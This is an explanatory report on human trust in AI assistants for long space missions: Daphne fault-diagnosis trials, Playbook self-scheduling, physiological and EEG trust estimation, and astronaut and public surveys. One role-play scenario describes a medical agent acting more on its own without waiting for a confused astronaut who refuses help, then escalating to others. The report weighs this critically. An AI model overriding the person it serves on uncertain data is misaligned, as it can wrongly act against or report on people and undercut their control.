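The differences in faults resolved and workload were statistically significant, and the difference in situation awareness was just short of significance. More than 70% of the 12 participants (at least nine) considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy. Because everyone worked both with and without Daphne, differences in ability between groups can't explain the gains.

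However, the faults came from systems for which HERA already had procedures, and most of Daphne's knowledge came from HERA procedures. The experiment therefore shows that Daphne helps people find and apply a known solution quickly, which is useful because a crew under pressure may fail to recognise a pattern that its manuals describe. The experiment provides no evidence that Daphne would help with an unforeseen fault.

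### Daphne in HERA

Crews then used Daphne during HERA's sixth campaign. In the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again with Daphne for half. Early in 2022, Selva and colleagues reported that all results so far showed significant improvements with Daphne.

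The full campaign did not confirm this. According to Texas A&M Engineering, where the researchers developed Daphne, using it did not significantly change how long HERA crews took to resolve faults. The podcast episode *More AI in Space* (This Week in Space, 2025) similarly summarises the findings as large benefits in the laboratory and mixed results with experienced crews.

Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, compares people's trust in the two settings using a standard 12-question questionnaire. The last column shows the standard error, which measures how much each average could vary by chance.

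| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.7 | 2.8 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
| HERA, working as a crew | The same 16 | 30.6 | 3.1 |

People working alone trusted Daphne 4.7 points less in HERA than in the laboratory, but the standard error of that difference is about 4, so it could easily be chance. It is also hard to tell why trust was higher when people worked as a crew than when they worked alone. In the first mission, the crew worked together only after everyone had worked alone, and on harder faults. Their trust might have risen because they were working together, because they knew Daphne better by then, or because they needed it more for the harder faults.

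### Why Daphne seemed to help less in HERA

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, told Texas A&M Engineering that training and experience probably explain part of the difference. Researchers can present only so many different faults, and someone who already knows how to fix a fault gains little from software that looks up the answer. The HERA crews had more time with Daphne and more chances to practise. By comparison, the five participants in a pilot study reported in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2021) received two hours of training and one worked example.

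This explanation is plausible, but unlike the students, the HERA crews included engineers and pilots, worked with hardware as well as screens, and lived in isolation. To separate these causes, researchers could give students in the laboratory as much practice as a HERA crew and see whether the benefit of Daphne shrinks. The HERA crews also totaled only 16 people, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

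Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that Daphne's speech recognition got much worse when they moved it from the laboratory to the HERA habitat, probably because of echoes. It confused words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". People with their hands on the equipment also needed to talk to Daphne without touching it. The researchers eventually dropped the spoken and written conversation feature for that campaign, so the crews used a more limited assistant than the designers had planned.

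If Daphne helped the HERA crews only a little mainly because they had practised, it might help more on a real mission. A crew that practised a repair before launch and first needs it 14 months later may be more like the students than the HERA crews. Nobody has tested this with Daphne, and 45 days is too short to test it.

### Using what the crew observes

The first version of Daphne relied entirely on its sensors and could not use the crew's observations. Dutta and colleagues give the example of readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a broken sensor. They planned a version that would ask an astronaut to look at the filter and combine her answer with the sensor data.

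Combining them requires artificial trust, since the software must assign a weight to her answer. Suppose the two causes seem equally likely, and she reports that the filter is clean. If people judge filters correctly 95% of the time, the chance that the sensor is broken rises from 50% to 95%. If she has been awake for 20 hours, and people in that state are right only 70% of the time, it rises to 70%. A second tired crew member who looked independently and agreed would raise it to about 84%.

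A designer could avoid the problem by having the software accept every report as true, which would do little harm if the astronaut was rested. If the astronaut was tired, the software would be wrong three times in ten while treating every report as certain, and the crew might replace a working sensor while the filter stayed clogged. Asking for a photograph of the filter would help, because the software or a crewmate could then check the report.

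### Whether trust followed Daphne's accuracy

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) later tested what happens when Daphne's advice is less accurate. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the assistant's recommendations and one without.

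People performed better, trusted the assistant more and felt more confident when it gave explanations. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. Comparing trust at different levels of accuracy is close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust, and people's trust did not clearly pass it.

The experiment had about ten people in each group, so it could have missed a real effect of the assistant's accuracy on trust. People's confidence in their own answers did change with the assistant's accuracy, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They may have blamed the difficulty of the task, or themselves, instead of the assistant. A spacecraft crew that did the same would keep consulting a poor adviser.

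Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, studied cases where Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain. In one session Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in words, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations were especially helpful in those cases. In the convoy experiment, by contrast, showing the age of a report made decisions worse, perhaps because an age alone is harder to interpret than numbers with reasons.

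### Letting crews plan their own day

A crew needs a schedule every day, whereas it has to diagnose faults only occasionally. A large team of flight controllers now draws up the schedule, and astronauts ask the controllers before changing it. Suppose an astronaut on Mars finishes a task 30 minutes early and a message takes 20 minutes each way. Her spare time will be over before the answer arrives, so it makes more sense to let her reschedule her own work.

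Playbook lets astronauts schedule activities by dragging them onto a timeline. It shows an activity in red if its position breaks a rule, for example because two people need the same equipment at once. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski tested the tool with 31 people who worked remotely and had little scheduling experience. Some had to fit 24 activities into a nearly empty day, and the others had to rearrange a day that was already full.

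Trust was high, at 5.94 out of 7 on average, and almost identical for the two tasks. It correlated with how people rated the experience of using Playbook:

| Rating of Playbook | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Clarity | 0.41 |

Trust did not correlate significantly with people's general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with touchscreens, their workload or their scheduling experience. Marquez and colleagues note that workload and experience probably varied too little to support strong claims. In a group this small, only correlations of about 0.36 or stronger are statistically significant, so weaker influences would not have shown up.

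The paper suggests that making software easier to use may help crews develop appropriate trust in it, but the experiment supports only part of this. Playbook worked equally reliably for everyone, so its performance could not have caused the differences in trust. "Dependability" is also nearly a synonym for trust, which would produce a correlation by itself. And trusting the tool may have led people to enjoy it more, rather than the reverse.

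Ease of use can raise people's trust in a tool without making that trust better match the tool's reliability. If a fault made Playbook miss one scheduling conflict in ten, it would look the same and be just as easy to use, so people would probably trust it as much as before until a missed conflict caused trouble. Ease of use still matters, because people avoid confusing tools. In an earlier study, one participant who had never used a touchscreen did not want to use the scheduling tool.

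Self-scheduling also requires mission control to trust the crew. Controllers give up decisions they used to make, and Playbook checks the crew's choices instead of the controllers doing so. *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) continued this work in the habitat and studied a software aid called "No-Go Zones". Its name suggests that it can mark the times when an activity isn't allowed before anyone tries to schedule it then.

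An aid like this should prevent mistakes, but it also gives the crew less reason to think about the rules. If the exercise machine broke this morning and nobody has entered this in the software, the timeline will still show the machine as free. Someone therefore has to be able to correct the software's information as well as the schedule.

### Estimating trust from the body and brain

Daphne could use an estimate of an astronaut's trust to decide when to explain itself more fully. Questionnaires would interrupt the astronaut's work, so researchers have tried to estimate trust from signals that sensors can record during that work.

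In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues had 12 people supervise a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Participants could accept each of the system's conclusions or review the images themselves. Each person worked with four versions of the system on four different days. The versions were right either 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants rated their trust in the system with a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings.

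Meanwhile, sensors recorded participants' heartbeat, breathing, sweat, eye movements, brain activity and the oxygen in the brain's blood. The researchers also used button clicks and survey answers about personality and attitudes. From these data they calculated 680 possible predictors, and software selected the most useful ones for a weighted sum.

To test the equation, the researchers left out one of the six trials in each session, fitted the equation to the other five and predicted the ratings in the missing trial. They did this ten times, choosing the trial at random. The equation explained 64% of the variation in the left-out ratings, with a typical error of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the ten tests, the error ranged from 0.07 for the most predictable person to 0.21 for the least predictable.

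This is a good result for such a difficult problem, but it probably overstates how well the method would work for a new person. The equation had already used other ratings from every person in the test. Some participants gave steadily high or low ratings, so knowing a person's usual level was a large advantage. If half of the variation in ratings was between sessions, a model that predicted only each session's average would explain about 50% of the variation. Rindfuss and colleagues leave tests on new people to future work.

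The equation also used about 320 predictors on average, fitted to 1,920 ratings, or one predictor for every six ratings. With so many predictors, some will match the data by luck. This may be why the equation explained 83% of the variation in the ratings it was fitted to but only 64% in the ratings it wasn't. One of the candidate predictors was also an answer people gave after each trial about how much they had relied on the system, which sensors could not pick up unnoticed.

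Even an average error of 0.13 could cause problems in use. Suppose Daphne offered an explanation whenever its estimate of an astronaut's trust fell below 0.5. If the astronaut's trust was really 0.6 and the errors followed a bell curve, about 21% of the estimates would fall below 0.5. At one estimate every 45 seconds, the astronaut would get about 17 unnecessary explanations an hour. Averaging several estimates would reduce that number but make Daphne slower to detect a real change in trust.

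Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used a similar satellite task but relied on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Like OPTIMo, their model treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes over time, but it infers the current level from brain activity. The relation between brain activity and trust need not be linear, so the same small change in a signal can indicate a large change in trust at one level of trust and a very small change at another.

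The researchers compared this model with one that allowed only straight-line relations and another that ignored time. The new model's estimates correlated significantly better with people's own ratings than either alternative's did. Its typical error was significantly smaller than that of the model that ignored time, but not significantly smaller than that of the straight-line model. The researchers rightly based these tests on one average per participant, because the hundreds of ratings from each person are not independent of one another.

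The comparison shows that it helps to track trust over time, but not whether the model is accurate enough for an astronaut whose brain signals it has never processed. The model also drew partly on high-frequency activity, and tense muscles in the face and scalp produce electrical signals at similar frequencies. If an astronaut clenched her jaw during a hard repair, the model might therefore wrongly indicate that her trust had changed.

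A crew of four could avoid the problem of new people by training a model on each astronaut before launch, but the model would then have to work in new conditions. Weightlessness moves fluid towards the head and affects the heart, and a year of poor sleep may change brain activity. Taking a fresh baseline before each session, as Rindfuss and colleagues did, would correct for a steady shift in a signal, but not for a change in how the signal relates to trust. The crew would have to go back to answering questions about trust from time to time to check for such a change.

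The equipment is another obstacle, because few astronauts would wear it for a routine task. In the 2025 experiment, two trained people helped each participant put on the sensors, which included a cap, a chest band, finger electrodes and special glasses.

### What 45 days can show about years

A Mars mission of two and a half years would last about 20 times as long as a stay in HERA. In longer simulations, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow in 2010 and 2011, and NASA has kept crews in a simulated Mars habitat for more than a year. But the evidence on Daphne, Playbook and trust signals comes from much shorter studies, so any conclusion drawn from it about a long mission is an inference.

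Skills probably fade when people don't use them, which may have contributed to the collision at Mir. HERA may make it seem that skills don't fade, because researchers deliberately give crews one fault after another. Twelve faults in 45 days, or about one every four days, is enough to keep people in practice. On a real mission, a crew might go months without a serious fault, and if it always used Daphne for small ones, it would get little practice at diagnosing faults without it.

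In the Daphne experiments, people do half of the tasks without the assistant. In a longer analog, researchers could repeat those unassisted tasks every two months to measure whether the crew was losing its ability to manage alone. If performance fell without Daphne but stayed the same with it, the crew would be losing that ability. A control crew that never had the assistant would show how much of the loss was due to time.

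Habituation also takes time and many encounters. In HERA, a crew member used Daphne to diagnose three faults alone and three with the crew. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, there is a 74% chance that she would see no errors in six diagnoses. Over 100 faults, she would see about five, perhaps after months in which checking its advice had seemed pointless. Laboratory evidence on automation bias gives some reason to expect that she would check less and less. But she might also learn which kinds of fault the assistant gets wrong, and 45 days is too short to tell which effect would be stronger.

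Fatigue affects trust in both directions between an astronaut and a machine, because a tired astronaut may accept the machine's advice just to save effort and may also give it worse information. Before each session, Rindfuss and colleagues asked participants how long they had slept and measured their alertness with a reaction test. A spacecraft could do the same and give less weight to reports from anyone who did badly on the test. Fatigue also makes trust harder to estimate, because software may infer that an astronaut trusts the system when she has stopped checking its conclusions only because she is tired.

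Trust formed in training may also be out of date by the time a crew needs it. In the satellite experiment, the last test came no more than a month after the training session. A Mars crew might learn to use an assistant a year before it first faces a dangerous fault. By then, engineers on Earth may have updated the software several times, so that it makes different mistakes from those the crew learned to expect. A short practice session after every update would help if the simulated faults included some that the new version gets wrong.

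Simulations also lack real danger. Trust involves vulnerability, but the carbon dioxide in HERA's simulated faults can't hurt anyone, and a volunteer who falls ill can go to a hospital. Paying people for good decisions, as the EEG experiment did, gives them something to lose, but only money. People might check a machine much more carefully if a mistake could kill them, or they might panic and do whatever it recommended.

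A study on the International Space Station could include some conditions that HERA lacks. Astronauts often stay for about six months, four times as long as a HERA mission, and they live with weightlessness and real risk. NASA could have them work with an assistant to diagnose simulated faults while controllers delayed their replies by 20 minutes. The astronauts would know that Houston could reply immediately if something went badly wrong, so they would still depend less on the assistant than a crew on the way to Mars.

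## Surveys and interviews with astronauts, specialists and the public

Nobody has flown far from Earth on a spacecraft that an AI system largely runs, so researchers have asked astronauts and specialists what they would want from such a system. Pollsters regularly ask members of the public how much they trust AI. Surveys can show what people want from machines but are a poor guide to how people will behave around them.

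### What astronauts would leave to AI

In June and July 2025, Stephanie Anderson, an engineer, sent an online survey to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports that 27 people started the survey and 25 finished it. Those who started included 17 analog astronauts and 8 people who had flown in space. When asked what part AI should play in decisions, 16 chose collaboration with people, 14 chose a tool for people who decide (some must have picked both), and nobody chose full autonomy.

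The survey then described four situations:

- running the life-support system, including rationing food and water
- routine checks, such as measuring propellant
- a broken carbon dioxide scrubber, with a backup working
- a hole in the hull that is letting the air out

Participants generally preferred the AI to be an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. They wanted more reliability as the danger grew, and in one situation 92% wanted the AI to work without errors at least 99% of the time. Up to 84% wanted it to explain its decisions fully, and nearly all wanted people to be able to override it at any time.

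Participants were most willing to risk an AI failure in scientific experiments. For life support, navigation and emergencies, they mostly accepted only minimal risk. Most felt uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without a person, and everyone wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with.

The 99% standard is less strict than it sounds. Life-support software that makes one adjustment an hour and gets 99% of them right will make a mistake about every four days, or more than 200 in two and a half years. Participants may have meant something much stricter.

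Their written comments include disagreements that the percentages don't show. One participant would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed people, even if it couldn't explain every decision. Another wrote that AI confidently tells lies, and that a crewmate who did the same would never fly. A third wanted engineers to freeze the software before launch, so that the crew would fly with the tested version. One asked for an AI that would point out the user's blind spots before a decision, which would require the AI to judge how far to rely on that user.

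Another participant's answers about risk depended on whether a person would have time to prevent the harm. The time available also limits how much an override can help.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But the respondents volunteered, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. If 21 of the 25 want full explanations but only half of the other 98 people do, the true share is 57%, not 84%. No respondent favoured full autonomy, but this is also weak evidence. If 11 of the 123 people favoured it, even a random sample of 27 would have about a 6% chance of missing them all.

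The survey shows that some people in NASA's crew offices hold these views, but not how common the views are, because the participants volunteered. Anderson argues that their varied experience helps the results apply to the whole group, but even a varied group of volunteers may differ from the people who didn't take part.

### Three directions of trust in medical care

Medical care is a difficult case for a supervised assistant because the person supervising it may be the patient. *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* (Wojdecka, Balint and Platt, 2025) describes interviews with 25 specialists in fields such as space medicine, astronaut training and engineering, followed by workshops of 3 to 15 people. Unlike Chan and colleagues' interviews with rover planners, these interviews focused on trust between people and machines. The aim was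 to design an AI medical agent for a crew that can't wait for doctors on Earth.

Wojdecka and Platt, in *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams*, define three directions of trust:

- **The astronaut's trust in the agent** is readiness to follow its advice, given what the astronaut knows of its performance and how supportively it behaves.
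- **The agent's trust in the astronaut** is its assessment of whether the astronaut can do a task, given their condition, their surroundings and what it already knows about them. This is a form of artificial trust.
- **The agent's trust in itself** is its confidence in its own data and model.

An agent that can't allow for its own errors may attribute them to a person. For example, a loose chest strap could make an astronaut's heart rate look dangerously high. An agent that treats the reading as certain will conclude that she is unfit to work, but if it can allow for a faulty reading, it can prompt her to tighten the strap.

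The agent's trust in the astronaut also determines what it shows. If it detects distress or a lack of oxygen, it offers fewer choices or gives direct instructions, much as a cockpit display shows less detail during an emergency landing. When its trust is high, it offers more detail. In one scenario, its trust rises when a medical officer joins the conversation, because the officer can do more than the patient.

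A simpler display should help an astronaut who is confused or in pain. But if the agent has misjudged the astronaut, it will be withholding information that the astronaut could have used to show the agent was wrong. Wojdecka and Platt therefore let the astronaut switch back to the detailed display.

### The astronaut who refuses help

At the workshops, specialists acted out medical problems on a mission to Mars, with one of them playing the agent. They recorded how trust changed in each direction as the conversation went on.

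In one scenario, an astronaut on the outward journey has been chosen to walk on Mars. He is severely sleep-deprived but does not report it because he worries about his medical privacy. The agent detects unusual sleep patterns, although its data sources disagree. It raises the matter with him, but he refuses to discuss it. He then becomes acutely confused. As his condition worsens, the agent's trust in him falls and it does more without waiting for him. It then calls in the medical officer and alerts the medical team on Earth.

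The confused astronaut has an understandable reason to keep quiet, since he could lose his walk on Mars if he speaks up. *Off-World Mental Health*, a paper on supporting crews in deep space, notes that astronauts have historically been reluctant to discuss psychological difficulties, partly because doing so could affect their chances of flying again. But a crewmate whose life may depend on him also has a strong claim to know that he is confused.

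He doesn't trust the agent with his secret, and the agent doesn't trust him to judge his own condition. The agent also has reason to doubt itself because its data conflict, so taking over from him on its own judgement would be risky. The medical officer can examine him without relying on the agent's sensors, so calling the officer is a better response than more automation alone.

His refusal to talk is only weak evidence that he is dangerously short of sleep. Suppose the agent first puts the chance of that at 30%. Suppose also that people in that state refuse to talk 60% of the time, and healthy people 30% of the time because they are busy or value their privacy. His refusal then raises the chance only to 46%. An agent that treated every refusal as proof of illness would report many healthy people.

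### Agreeing before launch when the agent may tell others

Wojdecka and colleagues propose giving each astronaut a private health display, separate from the one the crew shares. When the risk is low, the agent could help the astronaut in private and issue an "excuse note", presumably so the astronaut can rest without telling everyone why. When the risk is high, it would call in the medical officer or the rest of the crew. The crew would help write these rules during training, so they would know beforehand what the agent would pass on.

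More privacy could make the crew safer because astronauts might tell the agent more. In a hypothetical mission with 20 episodes of serious sleep loss, astronauts might tell the agent about only 8 if it reported every episode it learned of. Its sensors might catch 6 of the other 12, for a total of 14. If the agent kept the milder cases private, astronauts might tell it about 16, and its sensors might catch 2 of the other 4, for a total of 18. The crew would be better off if the agent could treat the private cases well and recognise when one had become dangerous.

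*Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment* makes the related argument that therapy delivered by software would protect astronauts' privacy and spare crew members the strain of being both therapist and crewmate to the same person.

An alert that astronauts agreed to beforehand is less likely to feel like a betrayal. However, the crew would have to decide what happens if the medical officer is the patient, or if someone takes off a sleep sensor to avoid triggering it. Their consent may also not be entirely free, because astronauts may fear losing their place on the mission if they object to the rules before launch.

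Nobody has shown that such rules would make astronauts speak up sooner. The specialists were acting, and Wojdecka and colleagues chose to put the interaction ahead of clinical accuracy, sometimes replacing a diagnosis with "Condition A and B". Role-play can reveal a conflict that designers have overlooked, but not how often astronauts would refuse help.

### Public distrust of AI alongside heavy use

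Public surveys reach far more people than studies of astronauts, but their questions are much broader. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll in which 1,397 US adults were asked how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI. Almost half (49%) answered "only some of the time", 27% "hardly ever", 18% "most of the time" and 3% "almost all of the time".

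YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trust AI in general, and AP-NORC (2026) asked whether AI will do more harm than good to society over the next decade. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes the largest study, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives that study's figures on AI use, and The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, gives its figures on trust.

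| Survey | Stated attitude | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 76% trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | 51% have used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in 2025 |
| YouGov, February 2026 | 58% trust AI not much or not at all | 63% have used AI, 23% regularly |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | 52% expect more harm than good, 14% the reverse | 11% use chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024 |
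| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | 46% are willing to trust AI | 66% use AI regularly |

The first two rows show how much question wording matters. Quinnipiac's figure for distrust is 18 points higher than YouGov's, although the polls were only about five weeks apart. Someone who trusts AI "a fair amount" may still think its information is right only some of the time.

If 76% of adults have little trust in the information AI provides and 51% have used it for research, then at least 27% have used it for research despite having little trust in it. A person who thinks a chatbot is often wrong can sensibly use it to find ideas and then check them, so the contrast between use and trust need not be the striking contradiction that one Quinnipiac professor calls it.

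However, The New Times reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures probably concern people who use AI at work. If the figures are right, many of these people rely on AI carelessly, though they may sincerely tell a pollster that they don't trust it.

People can want a person involved without distrusting the machine. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted to rely on both, while 14% wanted to rely on a person alone and 3% on the AI alone. Two readers may catch different errors, so wanting both can be reasonable. But if the doctor overrules the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, patients would do better with the AI alone.

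Few surveys measure how people feel about a machine judging them. Quinnipiac asked a related question, and 80% of respondents said they would not accept a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule. Astronauts might also object to a medical agent that could take them off a spacewalk.

### Driverless cars that most people have never ridden in

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 43% answered "not at all", 28% "not too", 16% "somewhat" and 7% "very" or "extremely". Only 5% said they ever ride in one, so nearly all respondents were predicting how they would feel.

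People who had ridden in driverless cars were more comfortable with them than people who had not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of riders would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of other people. A survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, found that having ridden in a self-driving car was the strongest predictor of comfort. Riders were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone in one or walking near one.

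Rides may reassure people, but comfortable people are also more likely to take a ride. If people who were already comfortable were about nine times as likely as others to try one, Pew's figures would look the same even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. Asking the same people before and after their first ride would help separate the two explanations.

Attitudes also depend on how much control the machine takes. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, six in ten people said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. In the same survey, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, 53% would not hail a robotaxi, but 64% wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car. That system takes control from the driver only briefly and for one purpose.

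### Why answers and behaviour can point in opposite directions

People appear wary of machines in surveys, yet in Robinette's staged fire, participants followed a robot they had just watched get lost. Both findings can be accurate, because someone answering a questionnaire about a driverless car is at no risk from it, while participants in the staged fire had to decide quickly whether to follow a particular robot they could see.

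People also answer surveys about AI in general, but they decide whether to rely on it one task at a time. Someone may distrust AI because they fear people will lose their jobs to it, and still accept its summary of a long document because reading the document would take an hour. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. We can't infer much from that increase about whether people now check a chatbot's answers more carefully.

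The same gap could appear on a spacecraft. Anderson's participants want to supervise the AI, understand its reasons and be able to override it. If months of good advice led them to stop checking the AI, they might still give the same survey answers. Researchers could test this by giving Anderson's questions to an analog crew before a mission, then comparing each person's answers with how often they checked or overruled the AI.
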